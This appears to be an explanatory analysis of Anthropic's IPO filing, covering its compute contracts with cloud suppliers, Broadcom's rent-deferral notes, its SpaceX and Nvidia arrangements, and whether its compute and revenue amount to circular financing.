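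The sections of a prospectus that list a company's main shareholders and its dealings with them are based only on voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the sections where an investor would normally look for conflicts of interest.

The suppliers still have commercial power, because Anthropic cannot run Claude without them and all three make competing AI models. The FTC's staff had warned that such partnerships give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about the labs. Forlini quotes similar warnings that Anthropic now gives its shareholders, that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about Anthropic that "could inform their competitive strategies".

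### Paying for unused capacity

All three cloud contracts require Anthropic to spend a minimum amount "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by the time the contract ends in 2036, it would owe roughly another $20 billion and receive no extra compute for it.

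The phrase protects the supplier if Anthropic's demand falls, but it does not entitle the supplier to payment for data centres it has not built. Sean points out that a cloud company collects the money only as it delivers working capacity. Microsoft had told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem. It can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Weak demand for Claude does not entitle Anthropic to end any of the three contracts. By contrast, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

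These terms make the cloud companies' future sales unusually secure, but only if Anthropic can pay. If each minimum is spread evenly over its contract, the three total about $35 billion a year, roughly half of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

The FTC's staff had worried that labs would find it hard to change suppliers, partly because of their contracts and partly because models built for one company's chips are difficult to move to another's. Anthropic has reduced the technical problem by buying from all three clouds and spending years building software that assigns work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic calls this capacity "a single, fungible pool". The contractual problem has grown with Anthropic's minimum spending commitments. Anthropic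 can move a job from Amazon's chips to Google's whenever that is cheaper or faster, but if its spending with Amazon then falls below the minimum, it has to pay Amazon the difference.

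## How do Broadcom, SpaceX and Nvidia finance the hardware that Anthropic uses?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic time on machines they provide. Anthropic has also agreed to lease machines directly. Broadcom supplies these machines and will accept debt in place of part of the rent. This is the clearest case of circular financing in Anthropic's filings, because Anthropic can spend the money Broadcom lends only on Broadcom's equipment. The arrangements with SpaceX and Nvidia are harder to judge because they involve more companies and mix suppliers' money with money from customers and lenders.

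### Broadcom's notes

The leased machines run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the chips' architecture and software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can manufacture from, and TSMC makes the chips. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, which it expected to start using in 2027.

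Anthropic committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to a draft of the prospectus described in *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story of 1 October carried by KSL. Anthropic's leases later rose to $161.2 billion. Under a separate agreement, effective 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept notes instead of rent for up to $42.0 billion, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion.

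An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee under the equipment lease. Anthropic can cover part of the fee by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo reports that the agreement forbids Anthropic from drawing this financing as cash.

Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash either. Each quarter the interest becomes part of the debt and starts to earn interest itself. The rate is 9 percent a year for notes issued in normal conditions and 13 percent for notes issued in what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". At 9 percent a year, a debt grows by 2.25 percent a quarter. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, or 20 quarters, it would owe:

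$1 billion × 1.0225²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

At the 13 percent rate, the same $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion.

Anthropic is more likely to issue notes gradually than all at once. If it paid $2.1 billion of each quarter's rent in notes for five years, it would reach the $42.0 billion limit. It would owe about $52.3 billion on the day it issued the last note, assuming the added interest does not count towards the limit.

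The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic repays a note with money from Claude's customers, Broadcom has let a customer pay late and earned interest. If the note converts, Broadcom has exchanged the use of its equipment for part of Anthropic, and no outside customer has paid for that equipment. Both cases fit the definition of circular financing, but critics have much more reason to worry about conversion. Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in its financing agreements, so outsiders cannot compare what each lender would receive.

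The notes probably explain none of the growth that either company reported before the listing, because Anthropic said in the draft that it did not expect to sell any before then. It may not need to sell any soon afterwards either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that even before the listing Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. With that much cash, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9 percent, although its spending commitments are large enough that this could change within a few years.

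Anthropic also had to give Broadcom collateral. KSL reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. If Anthropic defaults on certain payments or other obligations, a large part of its remaining rent could become due immediately, and the agreement would limit its use of the notes to pay it. The higher interest rate suggests that Anthropic could still borrow during some breaches, but it could not count on the full $42.0 billion in a serious one.

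Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest". Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware affect how much computing power Anthropic can obtain. If the equipment's price rose, Anthropic's rent would rise too, and it might then need to borrow more of that rent from Broadcom.

Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash on 3 May 2026, so it could not easily have lent $42 billion in cash. Accepting a note instead of rent doesn't require it to hand over any money, but it still has to pay TSMC and its other suppliers to make the equipment. The cash at risk is therefore the cost of that equipment, which is lower than the rent if Broadcom makes a profit. Broadcom can also name a financing partner, which would shift some of the burden to another company.

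### Outside lenders, with Broadcom's backing

Broadcom has another way to help Anthropic lease chips without lending it money. On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly, four financial firms announced a $63 billion deal to finance a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only for this deal (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing*, 2026). The vehicle borrows money, buys AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027.

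In this deal, banks and investors lend money to the vehicle, which uses it to pay Broadcom for the equipment. Anthropic then pays rent to the vehicle, which uses the rent to repay the lenders. Broadcom gets paid for its equipment without having to wait for Anthropic's rent.

Broadcom still takes a risk because it supports the equipment's residual value, which is what the equipment is worth when a lease ends or a tenant stops paying. Its support equals the first-lien part of the debt. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the equipment, and second-lien lenders, here led by Blackstone, collect from whatever remains. If the first-lien lenders had lent $50 billion, for example, and the used chips later sold for only $20 billion, a guarantee of this kind could leave Broadcom to cover as much as $30 billion.

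Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary published before the prospectus became public, describes an earlier deal with a similar structure. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising roughly $36 billion for a vehicle that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The debt consisted of two blocks of A notes, worth $6 billion and $25 billion, and $4.5 billion of B notes. Augment reports that Broadcom supported the residual value in this deal too.

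Semafor reported in early June that $4.6 billion of the debt, almost certainly the B notes, had no backstop from Broadcom. The buyers of those notes would depend on Anthropic alone. Some of the lenders approached said they had not seen Anthropic's finances in detail, and a few turned the deal down.

| Arrangement | Size | Who provides the money | Broadcom's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in place of rent | Up to $42.0 billion | Broadcom or a partner it names | Anthropic might not repay |
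| Apollo and Blackstone vehicle | About $36 billion | Outside lenders and investors | Chips might lose too much value; about $4.6 billion has no Broadcom backstop |
| October vehicle | $63 billion | Banks, Blackstone and other lenders | Chips might lose too much value, up to the first-lien amount |

Adding these amounts to Anthropic's $161.2 billion of leases could count the same equipment twice, because that total may already include the rent on the vehicles' equipment. The sum of these amounts also overstates how much Broadcom has lent, because only the notes are loans from Broadcom.

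The vehicles therefore fall outside a strict definition of circular financing, but a guarantee can have much the same effect. A bank that would refuse to lend $30 billion against Anthropic's rent alone might agree if Broadcom promises to cover a fall in the value of the chips. Broadcom then makes a sale that it might otherwise have lost. It pays nothing unless the guarantee is called, so anyone who looks only for circular cash flows will miss its role.

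For the same reason, the lenders' participation is weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than the totals suggest. In the earlier deal, lenders relied on Anthropic alone to repay only about an eighth of the debt. Those who refused may simply have wanted to see Anthropic's accounts, which it hadn't yet published. The accounts were public by 26 October, but the October vehicle's first-lien lenders still had Broadcom's support.

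Anthropic's disclosures explain only part of these deals. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that several companies have more than one role in the earlier deal and describe their roles in different documents. Apollo sponsors the vehicle, takes the first losses and buys some of its safest notes. Broadcom designs the chips and backs the debt, but identifies Anthropic only as "a customer" in a note to its June accounts. A reader needs both companies' filings to see that this customer is also the borrower behind the lease.

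Broadcom has a strong reason to take these risks. After its March earnings call, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would make $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in fiscal 2027, so Anthropic could account for more than a third of it. This comparison is rough because the estimate and the projection were made in different months and cover slightly different periods.

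Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom was following Nvidia, which had already put a "massive amount of its balance sheet" behind its customers. If he is right, chip companies now compete partly on financing, much as car makers compete on loan terms. A chip company that refused to finance a customer might lose the order to a competitor.

### Does Nvidia's money return through SpaceX and Anthropic?

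In October, Green gave a longer chain as an example of circular financing. Nvidia owns part of SpaceX, SpaceX borrows to buy Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is useful for thinking about this chain. It uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. In such a map, a cycle is a path that leads from one company through others and back to the first.

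Cen and colleagues note that some cycles are a sign of a healthy industry, while others may indicate circular financing. Their example is a company that invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Green's chain doesn't match that example because it includes purchases and rent as well as investments. A line between two companies on a map also doesn't show that the money from that transaction paid for the next one.

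Green valued Nvidia's stake in SpaceX at nearly $21 billion, but that is a poor estimate of how much of Nvidia's money SpaceX could have returned to Nvidia by buying chips. Nvidia may have paid much less for the shares, and SpaceX would have received only what Nvidia paid for newly issued ones. Any later rise in the share price, or any purchase from other investors, gave SpaceX no cash to spend.

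If SpaceX borrows the $40 billion it was reportedly seeking, the cash it pays Nvidia will come mainly from bondholders. Nvidia's stake in SpaceX may encourage them to lend, but they would be lending their own money. The stake also gives Nvidia an interest in both sides of the sale. That doesn't make the payment circular, but it is a reason to examine the price.

Anthropic rents capacity based on Nvidia chips from SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, and the contracts have grown quickly. The agreement that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 was worth up to $45 billion, according to the investment firm InterCapital, compared with up to $120.5 billion in the October prospectus. Zinner reports that the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

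At that rate, SpaceX would receive $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. In theory, some of the money from Nvidia's $10.0 billion purchase of Anthropic shares at the listing could pass through Anthropic to SpaceX and return to Nvidia as payment for chips. But Anthropic keeps that money alongside its customers' payments and other investors' cash, so no one can say which dollars paid the rent. The full $10.0 billion would cover only a little over three months of rent.

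Green's own July test, whether the customer would still buy without the supplier's funding, is more useful here. If Nvidia sold its SpaceX shares to another investor, SpaceX would lose no cash, so it would not have to close its existing data centres. Anthropic would still need capacity and had other investors' money and $17.0 billion of quarterly revenue to pay for it. The chain probably passes that test, though Nvidia's shareholding might help SpaceX to borrow on good terms.

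The more serious problem for SpaceX is that Anthropic can easily leave. The agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, the agreements would end around May and June 2027. At the full monthly rate, it would owe roughly $16 billion to $22 billion from December 2026 until then, depending on how the capacity is divided between the agreements. That is less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion in the headlines.

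Anthropic's rent is certain for only a few months, while a bond may last for many years, so bondholders who lend SpaceX money for chips cannot treat the whole contract as secure income. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't say which costs SpaceX would still have to pay if the agreements ended early. Whether or not Nvidia owns any of SpaceX, its bondholders face much the same risk as lenders did in the telecoms boom.

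The exit clause is also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX's AI arm makes competing models and could use the capacity itself. Before the contract grew, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity and the work of rebuilding its systems. A sudden move would probably cost more now that the contract is larger. Anthropic can leave easily only if another supplier has enough machines ready.

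### Nvidia's support for its customers

Nvidia helps its other customers more directly. It can buy shares in them, lend them money, or promise to pay if they run into trouble. These customers include neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips they have usually bought with borrowed money. In September 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion and lasts until April 2032.

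A promise like that makes lenders more willing to finance a neocloud's chips, because they know Nvidia will pay for any capacity that customers don't rent. If customers rent everything, Nvidia pays nothing and still makes the original sale. The money goes in a circle only if demand falls short and Nvidia has to pay to use chips it sold.

Not every neocloud has this kind of support. In June, Newsquawk's *Anthropic reportedly resists sharing financial info with lenders* also carried a statement from the neocloud Nebius that Nvidia gave it no guarantees or backstops and took no share of its revenue. Nebius described the relationship as "operational and technological" and not financial. But it had announced in December 2024 that Nvidia was among the buyers of $700 million of its new shares. Owning shares in a customer exposes Nvidia to a fall in their value but doesn't oblige it to rescue the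 customer.

Anthropic is connected to this financing partly through the companies it rents computing capacity from, which include the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale. If Nvidia helped one of them borrow, Anthropic would benefit from capacity that might not otherwise exist. But Anthropic's rent would still be an ordinary customer payment, not circular financing, unless Anthropic's own money could also be traced to Nvidia.

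Nvidia's largest reported plan of this kind involved OpenAI. Reuters' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia considered a $250 billion plan to support a data-centre project for OpenAI in Ohio and eventually cut it to $120 billion, which is still almost three times the limit on Broadcom's notes. The first figure was far larger than the support Nvidia was ready to give, as with its stalled $100 billion plan to invest in OpenAI.

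The Ohio plan shrank before Nvidia changed its chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading. Revell (2026) wrote in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO* that he left after reports about his private life. Nvidia named Kress, its chief financial officer, interim chief executive.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kress had pushed back as Huang took Nvidia further into investments worth billions of dollars, and The Information's *Interim Nvidia CEO Colette Kress Has Tried to Tame Nvidia's Riskiest Bets* described her in similar terms. Her objections show that Nvidia's finance chief saw risks in its investments in the AI industry, but not that she opposed financing customers altogether. As interim chief executive, she cannot simply withdraw guarantees that Nvidia has already signed, but she has more freedom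 over new deals. If she offers less support, neoclouds without strong finances of their own would probably find it harder to borrow, and Anthropic would have fewer places to rent Nvidia chips.

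## How much of Anthropic's computing is paid for with its suppliers' money?

The share paid for with suppliers' money could be anywhere from none to all, depending on whose money we assume Anthropic spent first. Money is interchangeable, so accounting records can't show whether Amazon's investment or a customer's payment covered a particular cloud bill.

In 2025, Anthropic could not have paid for its compute without investors, because compute cost more than it received from customers. By the first half of 2026, its revenue was well above the cost of compute.

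### Where the money came from and where it went

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, against revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Zinner reports that these costs were 55 percent of $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9.0 billion.

The table's third-quarter compute cost is an estimate based on total operating expenses, which rose by $6.9 billion from the second quarter. A non-cash charge for matching employees' donations made up $2.0 billion of the third quarter's expenses, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If compute accounted for the rest of the increase, it rose from $5.6 billion to about $10.5 billion. The true figure was probably lower, because other costs such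 as salaries probably rose too.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 9.0 | Up to about 10.5 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 160% | 55% | Up to about 62% |
| Other operating expenses | 5.3 | 8.0 | About 7.0 or more |
| Money from investor-suppliers | About 10.6 since 2023 | 30 to 45 | None reported |
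| Money from other investors | About 20 since 2021 | 66 to 81 | None reported |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | 20.3 | 131.7 | 131.9 |

The 2025 column shows investors' money as a running total because the amounts received in that year alone are unclear. The suppliers' $10.6 billion is Amazon's $8.0 billion of convertible notes plus the $2.55 billion that the FTC attributed to Google in January 2025. Google may have added more later that year.

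Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from all investors by the end of June 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus (Parekh, 2026). Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of that year, which leaves about $30 billion for earlier years.

Four sources account for nearly all of the $110.8 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, a round that Techzine calls Series G, and $65 billion in May. Google separately bought $10.0 billion of shares, and Amazon bought $5.0 billion.

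Anthropic said in its May announcement that the $65 billion included $15 billion from the largest cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. The separate purchases bring the total from suppliers to $30 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia also put some of their promised $15 billion into the February round, so the total could be as high as $45 billion.

The other $50 billion of the May round came mostly from investors with no compute to sell. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. Other large investors included the fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price and Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part, but Anthropic did not say how much they invested. The table counts them among the other investors, so it slightly understates the suppliers' share.

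In the third quarter Anthropic's cash barely changed, which suggests that it raised little new money.

### The highest and lowest possible shares

If Anthropic had spent its suppliers' money on compute before using anyone else's, it would have had about enough of that money left to pay its whole compute bill for 2025. Amazon and Google had supplied about $10.6 billion by the end of that year. Almazora's figures suggest that compute cost about $2.4 billion in 2024, a third of the 2025 bill. That would have left roughly $8 billion for 2025, minus whatever compute cost in 2023.

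In the first half of 2026, suppliers put in more than three times what Anthropic's compute cost, and the money left over would have covered the third quarter too. On this assumption, suppliers' money paid for about 100 percent of Anthropic's compute in all three periods.

Even if Anthropic had spent its customers' money on compute before anything else, it would have been $2.7 billion short of its 2025 compute bill, so investors of some kind had to cover at least 37 percent of the bill. Savings from earlier sales could not have covered the shortfall, because Anthropic's revenue was only $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023.

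But those investors did not have to be suppliers. Other investors had put in about $20 billion by then, so the share of computing paid for with suppliers' money could have been as low as zero, even in 2025. Anthropic still held $20.3 billion after paying all its bills that year, almost twice the amount that Amazon and Google are known to have supplied.

Customers' money exceeded Anthropic's compute bill by $7.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and by at least $6 billion in the third quarter. The lowest possible share of the bill paid with suppliers' money, or with investors' money in general, is therefore zero in both periods.

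This lower bound treats all revenue as customers' money, although Anthropic's suppliers also use and resell Claude. Even if as much as 45 percent of first-half revenue had come from the suppliers' own funds, the rest would still have paid for the compute.

Anthropic could also pay its other bills, such as salaries, from its operations. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, while capital spending was $482 million. Some of the cash from operations may have been interest on investors' money.

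| Share of compute paid for | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By suppliers, if their money went on compute first | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By investors of any kind, if customers' money went first | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| By suppliers, if customers' and other investors' money went first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A third method is to divide the computing bill in proportion to where Anthropic's money came from. Customers and investors provided about $127 billion in the first half of 2026, and 24 to 35 percent of that came from suppliers, so by this method suppliers paid for the same share of the computing. But the estimate depends on money Anthropic didn't spend. If Google had bought another $20 billion of shares and Anthropic had left the cash in the bank, the estimate would have risen even though Anthropic paid for its computing in the same way.

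Most of the investors' money stayed in the bank, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. The upper bound for 2026 is therefore arithmetically correct but a poor description of what happened, because it holds only if Anthropic spent its suppliers' money on compute and saved its customers' payments, and it had no need to do either.

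### Did the suppliers bring in the other investors?

The lower bound also has a weakness, because it treats the other investors' money as independent of the suppliers. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the economist Dean Baker argued in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) that Amazon and Google had paid for Anthropic's compute both directly and indirectly. He wrote that they gave Anthropic money, which it used to buy computing power from them, and that their investments were a "vote of confidence" that made others more willing to invest. If he is right, some of the $20 billion that others had invested by 2025 was also there because of the suppliers, even though none of it came from them.

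Baker added that a large company does nothing wrong by investing in a promising startup that is also its customer. He concluded that a "substantial portion" of the money Anthropic uses to buy compute from Amazon and Google comes, directly or indirectly, from those two companies.

Baker's claim fairly describes the money Anthropic has raised. Suppliers had provided about 35 percent of it by the end of 2025. They provided 27 to 41 percent of the new money in the first half of 2026 and 22 percent at the listing. The claim is weaker for the money Anthropic was spending by late 2026, when its revenue was well above the cost of its compute.

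The indirect effect is much harder to measure, because it depends on what other investors would have done without Amazon and Google. The suppliers' support probably mattered most in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic's annual sales were below $400 million and other investors had little other evidence by which to judge the company. They could infer from Amazon's investment of several billion dollars that a company with technical experts had examined Anthropic and that Anthropic would probably get the compute it needed.

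By May 2026 investors had much better evidence for valuing Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion. Independent firms led that month's funding round, and lead investors normally negotiate the price, so the cloud companies are unlikely to have set the $965 billion valuation themselves, as critics said they had in earlier rounds. The cloud companies had committed their $15 billion before the round, so their investment doesn't show that they thought Anthropic was worth that price.

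But Google and Amazon had agreed to their largest investments only one or two months before the May round. Knowing that two of the world's richest companies had promised Anthropic money and capacity may have reassured other investors, even if they based the price on revenue. Revenue and the suppliers' commitments grew at the same time, so their effects on the May round cannot be separated.

Investors who followed the suppliers' example also had reason to be careful. A cloud company that gets its investment back as sales risks only the cost of providing the compute, so its investment is weaker evidence that the lab is worth the price than one from an investor who sells the lab nothing.

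### Could Anthropic have obtained the compute without its suppliers' backing?

A lab with enough cash may still be unable to get the computing capacity it wants, because someone has to build the data centres and buy the chips first, often years before the lab pays for them. Lenders provide much of the money for this, and they may trust Google or Broadcom more than a young AI company.

In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply.

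About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips, through the Apollo and Blackstone vehicle that leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres that a company called Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

The table of Anthropic's cash excludes this debt because the lenders pay the companies that own the equipment and buildings. But about 91 percent of the debt has some support from Google or Broadcom, and lenders lent only $4.5 billion without that support.

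Lenders charged 5.75 percent on a $24 billion block of debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Epoch AI points out that the backed debt also gets repaid first, so Broadcom's support could be worth at most the full difference of 2.75 percentage points. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year, about 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue.

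Anthropic could afford to pay that much more, but it is less certain that lenders would have offered the other $30 billion at 8.5 percent. Investors willing to buy $4.5 billion of risky debt may not buy seven times as much, and some lenders had turned the deal down even with Broadcom's support. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, at least if suppliers back part of the risk. It has strong evidence for borrowing with that backing but little for borrowing without it.

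Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are better evidence that it could do without suppliers that are also its investors. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, so the agreements show that by 2026 a lab with fast-growing sales could rent a very large amount of compute from a company that had not invested in it, although on less secure terms than Anthropic's cloud contracts offer.

Compute without a long contract can also be expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and warned in its amended prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, that this "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year commitments. Most of the large multi-year contracts are with suppliers that have also invested in Anthropic. Multi-year prices are probably lower because the commitments are long. Anthropic could in principle offer any supplier a long commitment,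 but one with no stake in the company might want more proof that Anthropic could pay.

The evidence for 2026 does not show what would have happened in 2023 without suppliers' money. With $41 million of annual revenue, Anthropic could not have promised anyone $110 billion. It might have found other investors, but it would probably have raised less money or grown more slowly. Built In argues that AI startups have few other ways to pay for compute, which fits Anthropic's early years much better than its position at the listing.

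### The argument that later sales repay the cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this kind of deal in December 2025. He argued that a lab has to commit to a large amount of compute before it has the sales to pay for it, so a supplier with plenty of capital puts up some of the money, and later sales cover the cost. In his account, the circular payment is a temporary stage in building a business.

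Anthropic's results since then support him. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, it had $7.3 billion left after paying for compute, more than two and a half times its shortfall for all of 2025. Zinner explains that its costs did not rise as quickly as its sales because it had committed to much of the capacity in advance.

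"Repay" is imprecise here, though, because Anthropic owes Google nothing for the shares that Google bought. Anthropic uses its customers' payments to cover its next compute bill, and Google makes money on the investment only if the shares gain value.

The investment firm Janus Henderson considers this an advantage over older vendor financing. A supplier that holds shares in its customer "benefits only when its customer is successful" and has less reason to fill its order book with sales to weak customers. "Only" is too strong, because the supplier also profits from the compute it sells, even if the customer later fails. Still, a supplier that owns a large stake has more to lose from a customer's failure than one that has been paid in full.

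Anthropic's increasingly large commitments are a harder problem for Amodei's argument. Its 2026 sales covered the compute it used that year, but that is little evidence that future sales will cover the $895.4 billion it had committed by November. Its capital spending may not stay low either. Tully reports that Anthropic has started to buy some chips itself for data centres that other companies operate, instead of paying only for their use.

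Suppliers have promised Anthropic enough investment to cover about 27% of the computing it has committed to buy. In May 2026 the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge calculated that Anthropic had committed to spend $330 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that those companies and Nvidia had promised to invest more than $88 billion in Anthropic.

The figure is about 32 cents based on the minimum commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November. The $88 billion equals only about 10 percent of Anthropic's total commitments, or 15 percent with Broadcom's $42 billion of notes included. Even if the suppliers provide all of this money and Anthropic spends it all on compute, customers, other investors or new loans will have to cover about 85 percent of the total commitments.

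## How much of Anthropic's revenue comes from independent customers?

Most of Anthropic's revenue probably comes from independent customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bought at most about a third of what Anthropic sold in 2025, and probably much less. The exact share is not public, and it is hard to estimate because these companies also collect payments from other businesses that buy Claude on their platforms. Those payments are easy to mistake for the companies' own purchases.

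### Who buys Claude

Two customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece. Anthropic did not name them in its draft prospectus. The Information reported that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, later repeated the guess. Cursor and GitHub Copilot are coding tools that offer Claude alongside competing models.

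When the investors made their guesses, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $4 billion, and its two largest customers provided about $1.2 billion of that, or 30 percent. If these are the same two customers, Anthropic's dependence on them had fallen a little by the end of the year.

Microsoft owns GitHub, so if GitHub Copilot was one of the two customers, about an eighth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from a company that is now both its investor and its supplier. But Microsoft did not agree to invest until November 2025, so it would have made nearly all of those purchases before it had a stake in Anthropic.

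Businesses pay Anthropic far more than consumers do. Most pay by usage, which Anthropic measures in tokens, small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on the draft prospectus, divides 2025 revenue into about $3.8 billion of usage fees and $789 million of subscriptions. Customers in the United States provided nearly two-thirds of the total.

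Usage fees from businesses came to about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The remaining $3.2 billion includes individual subscriptions. Consumers who spend about $20 a month of their own money are Anthropic's most clearly independent customers, but they account for less than a fifth of its sales.

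Many of Anthropic's business customers can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, which is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign for several years and accept a minimum payment they cannot cancel. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the public filing, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

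Short contracts make Anthropic's future revenue less certain, but they make its past revenue better evidence of demand. A business that pays per use and can stop at any time probably keeps paying because it finds Claude useful. By contrast, Anthropic will owe Amazon minimum payments in 2035 even if it no longer needs the compute.

### Three payments that involve the cloud companies

Outside customers buy Claude through the cloud companies' platforms, and Anthropic pays the cloud companies fees for those sales. The cloud companies also buy Claude for their own use. Only these purchases are circular in the critics' sense, because the revenue comes from a supplier's own money.

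Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to outside customers on their cloud platforms. A business that already rents servers from Amazon can use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, without opening a new account or setting up a new way to pay. Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that it has "direct contractual relationships" with these customers and pays each cloud company a fee.

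These sales have grown from almost nothing to nearly half of revenue. Each amount below is the reported percentage multiplied by Anthropic's revenue for that period.

| Millions of dollars | Revenue | Share sold on cloud platforms | Sold on cloud platforms | Sold directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 11% | About 5 | About 36 |
| 2024 | 386 | 32% | About 124 | About 262 |
| 2025 | 4,590 | 47% | 2,160 | About 2,430 |
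| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 48% | About 7,800 | About 8,500 |

According to the headline of the 金融界 article, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue is tied to Amazon and Google. This is fair in that the two companies handle those sales, but readers could take it to mean that they are the buyers. 程 points out that the 47 percent consists of orders from end customers, not purchases by the cloud companies.

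At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it, up from 42 percent a year earlier, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's summary of Reuters reporting. Much of the money Amazon transfers to Anthropic may therefore have come from customers such as a bank or a retailer that used Claude through Bedrock, but anyone who traced only the transfers would count it as Amazon's.

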